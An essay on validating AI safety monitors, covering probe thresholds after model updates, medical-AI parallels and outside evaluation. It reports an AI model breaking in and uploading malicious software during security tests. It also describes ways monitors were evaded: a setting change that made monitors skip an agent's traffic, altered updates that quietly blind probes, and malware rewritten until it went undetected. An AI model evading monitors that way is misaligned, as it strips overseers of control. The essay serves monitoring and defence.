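Here T is the threshold and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Suppose T is 2.33 and the scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update. The estimated rate is then 1%. If the update changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimate rises to 6.4%. The check raises a warning when the rate at least doubles or falls by at least half.

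They tried both checks on 156 combinations of an update and a layer of the model, and counted a probe as damaged if its actual false-alarm rate had doubled or halved:

| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking (AUROC) | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

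The ranking check misses nearly all the damage because it doesn't use the threshold. The general test detects almost all of it but also flags nearly half of the undamaged probes, because other scores can change while the few near the threshold stay the same.

For most companies, the direct count is probably better. It works about as well as the estimate, is easier to explain and doesn't assume a bell curve. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 10 of 1,000 stored prompts lie above the threshold, so the count varies a good deal by chance. This matters less with several thousand stored prompts.

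### What resetting the threshold restores

If the false-alarm rate has changed, the simplest fix is to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold again, which requires no labeling. In Shire and Kim's nine tests of this method, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

The new threshold doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate, because the company chose it without looking at any harmful prompts. In the worst case, the Mistral base model, the sequence on one dataset was:

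| | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 40% |
| After the update, old threshold | 15% | 79% |
| After the update, new threshold | 1% | 35% |

On the other dataset, detection ended at 63%, down from 71% before the update. In the remaining tests, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose. A company that checked only the false-alarm rate would have concluded that the repair had worked perfectly in every case.

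To measure detection, the company needs labelled harmful prompts that it has kept out of training. A fairly small set can be enough to reveal large losses. If detection fell from 74% to 37%, the monitor would catch about 22 of 60 such prompts instead of 44, which would be hard to miss. A fall of five percentage points would change the count by only three.

The set also needs to cover each kind of harm separately. Shire and Kim altered updates to weaken detection of a single category at a time. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of the five stronger attempts cut detection by at least 10 percentage points and still passed both the ranking and false-alarm checks. A set of 47 to 99 labelled prompts per category revealed all three. They designed this test after seeing the attack's results, and it can't reveal problems in categories it doesn't cover.

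The stored prompts also need protection, because tampering with even a small share of them can make a monitor miss nearly all harmful prompts after a reset.

### When the ranking fails too

Some updates make a probe worse at ranking inputs. Duan trained probes on two small models, applied 12 kinds of update and made 2,520 comparisons across layers and training runs. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 1% to 3% of comparisons after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. About one fine-tuned case in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

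The kind of harm also mattered:

| What the probe detects | Cases with an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that sound similar | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

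For high-stakes situations, the detection rate fell by 12 points even though AUROC barely changed. These detection rates are measured with false alarms held at 1% after the update, so a new threshold would not recover the loss.

Shire and Kim saw much smaller changes in AUROC after fine-tuning, and they can't explain the difference. The two studies used different models, training data and ways of reading the activations. Shire and Kim's main results also come from each probe's best layer, and the AUROC fell further at some other layers.

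Duan found that the lost information was usually still in the model. A probe retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A less expensive repair needs no labels. The company runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. In a test of 216 cases, this repaired all 111 that needed it.

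Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, but meeting either criterion doesn't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tried two versions of the map on their own updates. With one, the false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tested. The other did better but still missed the target in three to six of nine cases, depending on the group. A company that uses this repair should therefore choose a new threshold afterwards and measure detection again.

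An update to the monitored model affects text-based guard models less directly, but the new version may write differently or use tools in a different order. The guard model itself may also change. Shire and Kim left successive versions of Llama Guard out of their main comparison because its list of harms had changed between releases. After a change like that, the number of alarms may differ only because the definition of a violation has changed.

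### When the users change

Suppose a law firm opens its research chatbot to its criminal lawyers. Questions about poisoning and fraud become routine, and the false-alarm rate rises even though neither the model nor the monitor has changed. The firm needs harmless prompts from the criminal lawyers, because its stored prompts came from the earlier users.

A company can adjust the threshold automatically so that the monitor always flags the same share of traffic. This works if only harmless requests have changed, but it is dangerous if misuse has increased. For example, if 1% of prompts are harmful, a monitor that flags 70% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones flags about 1.7% of all prompts. If the harmful share rises to 5% and the company holds the total flagged at 1.7%, the monitor can flag at most about a third of the harmful prompts, even if every prompt it flags is harmful.

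Shire and Kim found the same effect with real probes. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% across an update, a threshold based on live traffic caught 21% to 32% of the harmful prompts. When the share rose to 25%, the threshold caught 4% to 7%. If alarms suddenly rise, someone should therefore read a sample of them before anyone changes the threshold.

### The cost of upkeep

A shared monitor needs much less maintenance. Suppose a developer has 200 customers and updates its model four times a year, and each customer makes three important changes a year, such as adding a tool or a new group of users. Each customer then has seven events a year that could affect a monitor, or 1,400 across all customers. Assume that fully revalidating a monitor takes 40 hours and resetting a threshold takes one hour, mostly spent reading the highest-scoring prompts.

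| Arrangement | Full revalidations a year | Separate threshold resets a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universal monitor | 4 | 0 | 160 |
| Shared weights, local thresholds | 4 | 1,400 | 1,560 |
| A separate monitor for each customer | 1,400 | 0 | 56,000 |

The hours are invented, but the last row would be by far the largest under most reasonable assumptions. The first row is low partly because nobody checks the customers' 600 changes. If customers fine-tune their own copies of the model, even a shared probe needs a separate check for each copy, because fine-tuning often damaged the probes in Duan's benchmark.

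With a universal monitor, one bad update can affect all 200 customers on the same day. The VA has used one risk algorithm across its national health system, and *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that the share of patients it correctly flagged as high-risk fell from 1.8% to 1.4% over the study period. However, a failure at 200 sites is easier to notice, at least if it produces more alarms, and one repair fixes it everywhere.

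Separate monitors protect against a shared failure only if they fail for different reasons. If 200 companies each train a probe on the same model, an update to that model could damage all 200 probes, and each company would have to find and fix the fault on its own. Running a text-based guard model alongside a shared probe would probably give better protection, because a change in activations doesn't affect both in the same way.

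### When to check

A fixed schedule alone is too slow. If a company tests its monitor every three months and an update damages it at a random time in between, the monitor will run in that condition for about six weeks on average. The company knows when most updates are coming, so it can test the monitor before the new version goes live. A reasonable schedule would combine three kinds of trigger:

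| Trigger | Check |
|---|---|
| Model update: a new version, a fine-tune, or a change to the standing instructions or prompt format | Before release, measure false alarms on stored harmless prompts and detection on labelled harmful ones, then reset the threshold if necessary |
| Model update: quantization only | Run a quick version of the same test |
| Traffic change: a new tool, language or group of users | Collect new harmless examples and simulate attacks that use the new tool |
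| Time: every week | Compare the number of alarms and the spread of scores with their normal range |
| Time: every three months | Have people review a random sample of traffic, and replace outdated stored prompts |

Changes to the prompt format are easy to overlook. In three of Shire and Kim's updates, the text around the user's prompt changed along with the model. The probes then flagged safe but dangerous-sounding prompts 2.4 to 10.4 times as often as before, although the change in the model may have caused part of the increase.

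Duan's results suggest how a company with more monitors than it can test at once could choose which to test first. A statistical model ranked probes by how much an update was likely to damage them, using only information available before the update, such as the kind of fine-tuning and the probe's original accuracy. Testing the probes in that order found failures much faster than testing them in random order. Duan recommends using the ranking only to decide what to test first, since a probe with a low predicted risk may still have failed.

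The weekly check needs both an upper and a lower limit on the number of alarms. If a monitor normally raises about 100 alarms a week and they are independent, the count will usually vary by about 10, so it would rarely fall below 70 or rise above 130 by chance. In practice, alarms tend to come in clusters, so the limits should be wider and based on the company's own past weeks. The company should investigate a count below the lower limit just as it would one above the upper limit. After the Mistral-7B-Instruct update, a monitor whose alarms had nearly all been false would have gone from 100 alarms a week to about six.

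## Where does the comparison with medicine fail?

A hospital usually finds out which patients had sepsis. If the alarm misses a patient, that patient gets sicker, and the record shows the blood cultures, antibiotics and organ damage. But an AI agent that copies customer data to the wrong place may leave no trace that anyone looks at.

Anthropic had trouble finding break-ins by its own models, even with complete transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from security tests and found three incidents, but missed a batch that contained a fourth. Staff found the fourth in August 2026, seven months after it happened, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator.

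Knowing what later happened to patients can expose faults in a prediction tool that nobody noticed at the time. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm system in a Swiss intensive-care unit that predicted lower risk the longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The staff could not see this pattern, but the researchers found it by linking each prediction to what happened next. Hospitals often fail to use this advantage. According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring.

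### Cases that nobody checks

Cancer screening is a closer medical parallel than sepsis. Doctors send people with abnormal scans for a biopsy and most of the others home, so they learn little about the cancers that the scan missed. Verification bias is the error that comes from judging a test mainly on the cases it flagged. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 people:

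| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 400 |
| People who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five missed cancers represent about 50. The corrected detection rate is 57%. The bias also inflates the false alarm rate, which appears to be 42% but is 9% after correction.

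A company that reviews only the sessions its monitor flags will never record a miss, so its detection rate will look like 100%. To correct this, reviewers can read a random sample of unflagged sessions and use it to estimate the total number of misses. If they open unflagged sessions only after a customer complains, they won't find the misses that customers don't notice.

Random audits remove the bias but can leave the detection rate very uncertain. In the cancer example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the estimated rate from 77% to 87%. The uncertainty is greater for an AI monitor in a deployment where one transcript in 10,000 contains misbehavior. Suppose the monitor has raised 90 true alarms in a million transcripts, and reviewers find no misbehavior in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged ones. The monitor could still have missed almost 1,000 cases, so its true detection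 rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 100%.

Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, if they then weight each case correctly. They also have to recognise misbehavior. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 harmless ones.

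User reactions are a partial record of outcomes. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained. But a person who gets useful help with a fraud has no reason to complain.

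For rare harms, the lack of outcome data favors a universal monitor, because a developer with many customers can collect far more confirmed misses than any one of them. The developer still needs customers to help with labels, since often only the customer knows whether, for example, it wanted some rows of data deleted.

### Attackers who test the alarm

People who misuse AI study its safeguards, whereas the bacteria that cause sepsis don't try to evade the model that predicts it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group was evading security software, but an attacker could test and evade an AI monitor in the same way. A detection rate measured on last year's attacks may therefore overstate how many of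 this year's the monitor will catch. An attacker might also find a way past a monitor in an afternoon, whereas EuroSCORE's predictions became inaccurate over a decade.

Attackers can practise against a universal monitor without alerting their target. They can open their own account, try different wordings until one gets through, and then use that wording at every other company with the same monitor, although the developer may notice the practice attempts. With a local monitor, they have to experiment on the target itself, where each failed attempt may raise an alarm.

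It is less clear whether companies as a group are safer with different monitors. Suppose there are 20 companies, and any one monitor has a 10% chance of containing a weakness that an attacker can find. If all 20 share a monitor, there is a 10% chance that all are exposed. If they have separate monitors with unrelated weaknesses, there is an 88% chance that at least one is exposed, but little chance that more than four are. In both cases, an average of two companies are exposed.

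The better arrangement depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for instructions to make a weapon needs only one weak monitor, and varied monitors make one easier to find. A thief who wants to rob as many companies as possible would have the same number of victims on average under either arrangement, but varied monitors make a theft from all 20 unlikely. The shared monitor may also be better built. If the developer's larger budget reduced the chance of a weakness to 5%, the average number of exposed companies would fall to one.

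There is a little evidence that misusers avoid the better-guarded models. Almost all the cases in Anthropic's threat report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. The only one involving the more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos class was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June. The report also includes only cases that Anthropic detected and considered notable.

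### Who can see the traffic

Hospitals generally hold their records separately, and medicine has no widely adopted standard for recording each use of AI, as Noori and colleagues point out. An AI provider, by contrast, may process traffic from thousands of companies, which helps it detect attacks spread across several of them. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals who stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The organisations under attack could not see the AI traffic, and the key's owner might have noticed only unfamiliar use of its account. A provider could compare that use with attacks elsewhere.

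Privacy rules limit the data that AI safety monitors can use. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and replies from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a monitor that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss such misuse. But many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with this retention requirement.

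Both large providers then looked for a compromise. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's logging requirement with a new OpenAI system for businesses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across a customer's interactions. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. In September, Anthropic announced a similar system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer's reviewers.

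*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system entered public beta in November. Its alerts contain no prompts or replies. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stay in its environment.

Under these arrangements a provider can run the same monitor for everyone, but its staff can't read a customer's transcripts to see whether an alarm was true. They also can't audit unflagged transcripts, so the customer has to do that to correct verification bias. If a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer normally sees nothing. The provider's wide view is therefore a good argument for universal monitors only where the provider still has it.

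Central monitoring also has blind spots. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. When Anthropic rescanned the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse. Sending a forbidden test prompt through each platform would probably have revealed the fault much sooner.

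### When one miss matters most

A missed case of sepsis can kill one patient, whereas the harm from a missed AI attack might range from an hour of lost work at one company to harm to thousands of people. The share of attacks caught can therefore be a poor measure of how much harm a monitor prevents.

Suppose a bank expects 1,000 small frauds a year, costing $1,000 each, and has a 10% chance of an attack that would cost $100 million. It can choose between two monitors:

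| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Small frauds caught | 95% | 70% |
| Chance of catching the large attack | 50% | 90% |
| Expected loss from missed frauds | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected loss from a missed attack | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $5,050,000 | $1,300,000 |

Monitor A catches far more cases, but monitor B is much better for the bank. The earlier formula for net benefit would get this wrong, because it gives every true alarm the same value.

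When Anthropic tested its monitors on the break-ins, the monitors that read the models' reasoning caught all but one of the incidents tested. They missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository.

Severe cases are also too rare for ordinary validation. After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and testing, and found no further incidents as serious. Validators therefore have to simulate such events. Because realistic simulations are expensive and the victims may be outside the company using the AI, this favors a universal monitor for the worst harms. But a company can judge better than its provider how bad it would be to lose a particular database.

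### Monitoring by capability

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that lessons from sepsis models may not apply to language models even inside a hospital. Developers train a sepsis model for one task on a bounded group of patients. The model fits that group too closely, so we can expect its accuracy to fall when the patients change. A general language model that writes a hospital's discharge summaries was not trained specifically for that task or on that hospital's patients. Kellogg and colleagues expect its performance to vary with prompts, local software and outdated knowledge, but see no reason to assume it must decline in a new population.

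They therefore want hospitals to organise monitoring around capabilities, such as summarising, translating or acting as a safety guardrail, and pool results from all the tasks that use the same capability. They imagine a hospital where a language model summarises hospital stays, writes notes from recorded visits and drafts discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the errors, it finds that they happen when the input is too long, and shortens the input for all three tasks.

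Some invented numbers show why pooling helps. Suppose three tasks each normally have two such errors a month, and one month each has four. A single task would have four or more by chance about one month in seven, so no team would worry. But the total is 12 instead of the usual six, and a total that high would happen by chance only about one month in 50.

The total would also be 12 if one task had eight errors and the others had two each. In that case the fault is probably in that one task's prompt or software, and changing all three tasks could do harm. The hospital needs to look at both the total and the count for each task.

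Kellogg and colleagues offer only this imagined case as evidence that monitoring by capability works better. Results for AI monitors are mixed. Claude's self-assessment detected fraud even though its monitor training included no examples of fraud, which suggests a general ability. But language models that judged tool calls did much worse on AgentDojo than on hand-picked examples. The argument also fits guard models better than activation probes, which developers train, much like sepsis models, on a particular set of labelled examples.

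Even a monitor with excellent general abilities would need some local information. It can't work out from general knowledge which cloud folders a company has approved. A biology institute's harmless traffic will also look different from a bank's, so each may need its own threshold.

Kellogg and colleagues concede much of this. They would keep individual oversight for very risky uses, such as a model that recommends treatment without a clinician's review. They also accept that some things worth monitoring may be unique to one institution, that the same fix may not suit every task, and that hospitals still need to evaluate a model before using it. Their argument is a good reason to pool much of the routine monitoring but a weaker reason to skip the first local test, especially since they expect language models' behavior to vary unpredictably across populations.

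### What counts as one deployment?

A sepsis model has a fairly clear place of use, even if a hospital needs separate thresholds for its wards and emergency department. A general agent, however, might answer email, edit code and pay invoices in one morning. A single false-alarm rate for the whole company could hide a very high rate for invoices, but there may be too little data to validate the monitor separately for each kind of task. Certifying a 5% false-alarm rate takes 59 independent harmless cases, so an agent with 50 kinds of task would need 2,950, and some tasks may come up only once a year.

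Defining a deployment by the agent's access, meaning its tools, its data and the people who can send it instructions, may be more practical. These change less often than its tasks, and they limit the damage it can do. Giving the agent access to the payroll system would create a new deployment, while asking it to write a different kind of email would not. This definition still fails when harmless traffic changes but access doesn't, as when the criminal lawyers started using the law firm's chatbot.

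A company could also postpone the decision. The logging format that Noori and colleagues propose records every call to a model and can link the calls that belong to one run. A company with such records could group an agent's work by tool, user or type of data and see where the error rates differ. But if it tries enough groupings, some will look unusual by chance, so it should choose the groups using older data and test them on new cases. Similarly, the statistical guarantees for audits in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) hold only if the auditor fixes the system and the sampling rule before looking at the labels.

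Some uses of a language model will not appear in any plan. Kellogg and colleagues warn that employees may refine prompts for a use of their own without reporting it. Nobody will have collected harmless examples or simulated attacks for such a use, so its only protection is whatever monitor covers the whole account.

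## Who should validate a monitor: the developer, the deployer or an outsider?

Suppose a software company deploys a coding agent with a monitor supplied by the agent's developer. The developer, the company or an outside evaluator brought in by either could validate the monitor. Each has information the others lack and some reason to be lenient.

| | Can see | Often can't see | Reason to be lenient |
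|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the training data and attacks on many customers | What one customer permits, and what mistakes cost that customer | It sells the monitor |
| Deployer | Its own traffic, rules and costs | The weights, and failures at other companies | It pays the reviewers and loses time to false alarms |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the other two let it examine, sometimes at several companies | Anything they withhold | It may want to be invited back |

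A deployer has an easily overlooked incentive to raise the monitor's threshold. Its programmers get fewer interruptions the same day, while the attacks it then misses may come to light much later or never, and may harm other people. A developer is better placed to notice a pattern across customers, as Zhang and colleagues did when they found large-scale misuse through self-assessment.

### Which hospitals test their tools?

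American hospitals mostly buy their prediction tools and decide for themselves how much to test them. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The survey asked those hospitals how many of their models somebody had evaluated with the hospital's or health system's own data:

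| Kind of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Hardly any hospitals seem to have answered "none". The "don't know" answers are more worrying, because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, typically its chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model, the hospital probably isn't acting on any test results.

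Responsibility is also often shared. About three quarters of the hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating models, and 38% named four or five. Chang and colleagues liken this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check the same model. This can work well if each has a definite task, but otherwise each may assume another has done the testing.

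The average hides large differences between hospitals:

| Type of hospital | Share that tested all or most models for accuracy, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Member of a hospital system | 76% |
| Independent | 41% |
| Customer of the leading record-software company | 80% |
| Customer of another company | 52% |
| Critical access hospital | 59% |
| Other hospitals | 74% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in health systems but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The true share with useful local evidence is probably lower, because the data are self-reported, only about half of the hospitals responded, and a hospital that calculated one detection rate years ago could count as having tested its model.

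Paige Nong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*. According to the University of Minnesota's summary, 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or had developed their own models. Hospitals that relied on models built elsewhere were therefore less likely to check them.

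### What American rules ask of makers and hospitals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, finalised guidance in December 2024 on predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan can include changes that differ between hospitals, so it gives the manufacturer a legal way to recalibrate a model locally, but it is up to the manufacturer to use it.

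Hospitals also need to know how a maker tested its model. A federal rule finalised in December 2023 required makers of certified health record software to give customers this information, including any external validation, for the predictive tools they supply. In December 2025 the government proposed to drop the requirement.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that gives hospitals a larger role in validation. It encourages hospitals to validate tools locally, monitor them after installation and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them.

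Stanford HAI argues that monitoring "cannot rest solely with individual institutions" and that policymakers should consider requiring vendors to enable it as a condition of deployment. Because vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work, oversight by an independent body may be needed. For radiology, Stanford HAI suggests the American College of Radiology, which already accredits imaging facilities.

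The same brief describes a way for a hospital to check a closed product without the vendor's help. Five separate models analyze the same brain scan as the product, and the share that agree with the product indicates how much a radiologist should trust its result. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings about low agreement consistently helped when the product had reported a bleed. When it had reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, false warnings often outweighed the benefit.

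A company could similarly run a second guard model alongside a closed monitor and have someone read the cases where the two disagree. This check would still miss attacks that fool both.

### Faults that no single hospital can see

Even if every hospital tested its own tools, there might be nobody watching for failures across hospitals. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) argues this using the examples of a pneumonia model and Epic's first sepsis model.

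Researchers trained the pneumonia model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUROC was 0.931 on other X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model could do well by detecting which hospital an image came from. A rule based only on the hospital, which ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, had an AUROC of 0.861. Neural networks could identify the hospital system of these images with more than 99.9% accuracy.

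A local test at Indiana would have shown that the model did worse there, but not why. To find the cause, researchers had to compare hospitals and vary the prevalence of pneumonia in the training data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other, the model did better on images from those two hospitals and worse on images from elsewhere.

The Epic example supports the argument less well. A test at one hospital, Michigan Medicine, exposed the model's weakness. By then, hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model and no organisation was collecting their results, which was the larger failure.

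The paper proposes testing widely used models at several institutions before release, then having selected "sentinel" hospitals report their results to a central observatory. These hospitals should vary in their patients and resources, because hospitals least able to check a model may be the most exposed to its faults. The organisers would agree in advance on what result would require pausing the model and who could order it. The design is sensible, but nobody has tested it, and the paper leaves open who would pay and what legal authority the observatory would have.

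An AI developer could do much of this more easily because its customers already use its service. Suppose a fault makes a monitor miss one serious error a year at each of 200 companies. Each company would see what looks like an isolated accident. A developer that received every report would get about four a week and could look for a common cause. But companies may not want to report embarrassing failures, and a developer whose customers keep their own data won't learn of them otherwise.

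### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system, which develops it (or has it developed) and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. The Act's strictest requirements for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test the systems' accuracy, state it in the instructions, monitor the systems after sale and report serious incidents. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch how it performs, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. They have no general duty to measure its error rates on their own traffic.

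In July 2026, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many of these duties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates:

| From | Who is affected | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Enforcement begins. The most advanced models' providers must address risks including cyberattacks and loss of human control |
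| December 2027 | Providers and deployers of certain high-risk systems | The high-risk rules apply |
| August 2028 | Those with high-risk systems built into regulated products | The high-risk rules apply |

Providers of high-risk systems will still need a plan for monitoring them after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the European Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the plan, but must publish guidance that includes one by 2 September 2027.

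A coding agent at an ordinary software company probably doesn't count as high-risk, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. The company would have few duties under these rules, even if its agent could delete every customer's data. The developer of the underlying model would have more duties, but these cover the model's general risks and don't guarantee that the monitor works at this company.

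Suppliers' advice fills part of the gap. Ovalle and colleagues recommend setting thresholds locally, and Feng and colleagues recommend testing a guard model under local policies. A company needs to do both, since a threshold set under one policy may be wrong under another.

Cloud filters have often limited customers to a few settings, such as low, medium and high in Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. This is convenient, but a customer can't tell from the word "medium" how many of its harmless requests the filter will block. To find out, the customer has to run the same sample of harmless requests at each setting and count how many the filter blocks.

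### Evaluators inside the developer

A customer usually can't check a developer's claims about its monitors. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are so new that their limits are poorly understood. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies backed embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access like an employee's.

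METR had tried this at Anthropic in March. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the company's internal agent monitors. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the monitor's accuracy on a fixed set of transcripts would not have revealed the flaw, because it affected whether transcripts reached the monitor at all. In October METR published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that found gaps.

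Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants to organise such work around specific claims. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply this to the monitors that watch a developer's own agents. Their six proposed claims include:

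- Coverage: monitors run wherever the developer uses its models internally.
- Capability: the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, roughly an AI running inside the company outside its developers' control.
- Trust: the monitors are themselves trusted.

The coverage claim is the easiest to disprove, since one unmonitored agent is enough to do it. An evaluator could start a harmless test agent in each team's environment and check which of these agents appear in the monitoring records.

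The capability claim needs a number before anyone can test it properly. By the earlier formula, if the monitors caught all of 59 independent simulated attacks, the evaluator could be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of similar attacks.

Trust matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If the agent and its monitor are copies of the same model, the fault that led the agent to misbehave might also lead the monitor to miss the misbehavior. An evaluator could check for this by running an unrelated model as the monitor on the same transcripts and comparing the results.

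Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that Apollo has begun at OpenAI. Six people will work inside the company for four months, looking for models that subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will examine training, evaluations and internal deployment, and whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what the evaluators couldn't examine.

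These arrangements don't validate monitors in customers' own deployments. OpenAI's offices are one deployment, with unusual users and tools. A good result there would be evidence that OpenAI builds and maintains monitors competently, but a bank would still need to know how many of its own harmless transactions a monitor would block. There are also too few qualified evaluators to visit every customer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that even visits to the leading developers could take evaluators away from other safety work.

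### Can an outsider stay independent?

An evaluator inside a company depends on that company for access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also says that evaluators should refuse payment that depends on their findings and keep full editorial control of their reports.

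The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that these conditions are enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he points out that the Forum's members share staff and funders with each other and with the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that the employment check in the Forum's more detailed standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In one invented example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary during the evaluation.

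Some of these gaps have known remedies. In American banking, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator's hope of future access is harder to deal with, because it may lead them to soften a report without any payment or promise. This is a serious worry, but it doesn't show that any particular evaluation was biased, and METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic.

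A legal duty to undergo evaluation would help, since a developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by ending outside reviews. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its AI safety law. But if the developer chooses the auditor, it can still replace it with a more lenient one the next year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning auditors, or reduce it by requiring several evaluators with different funders.

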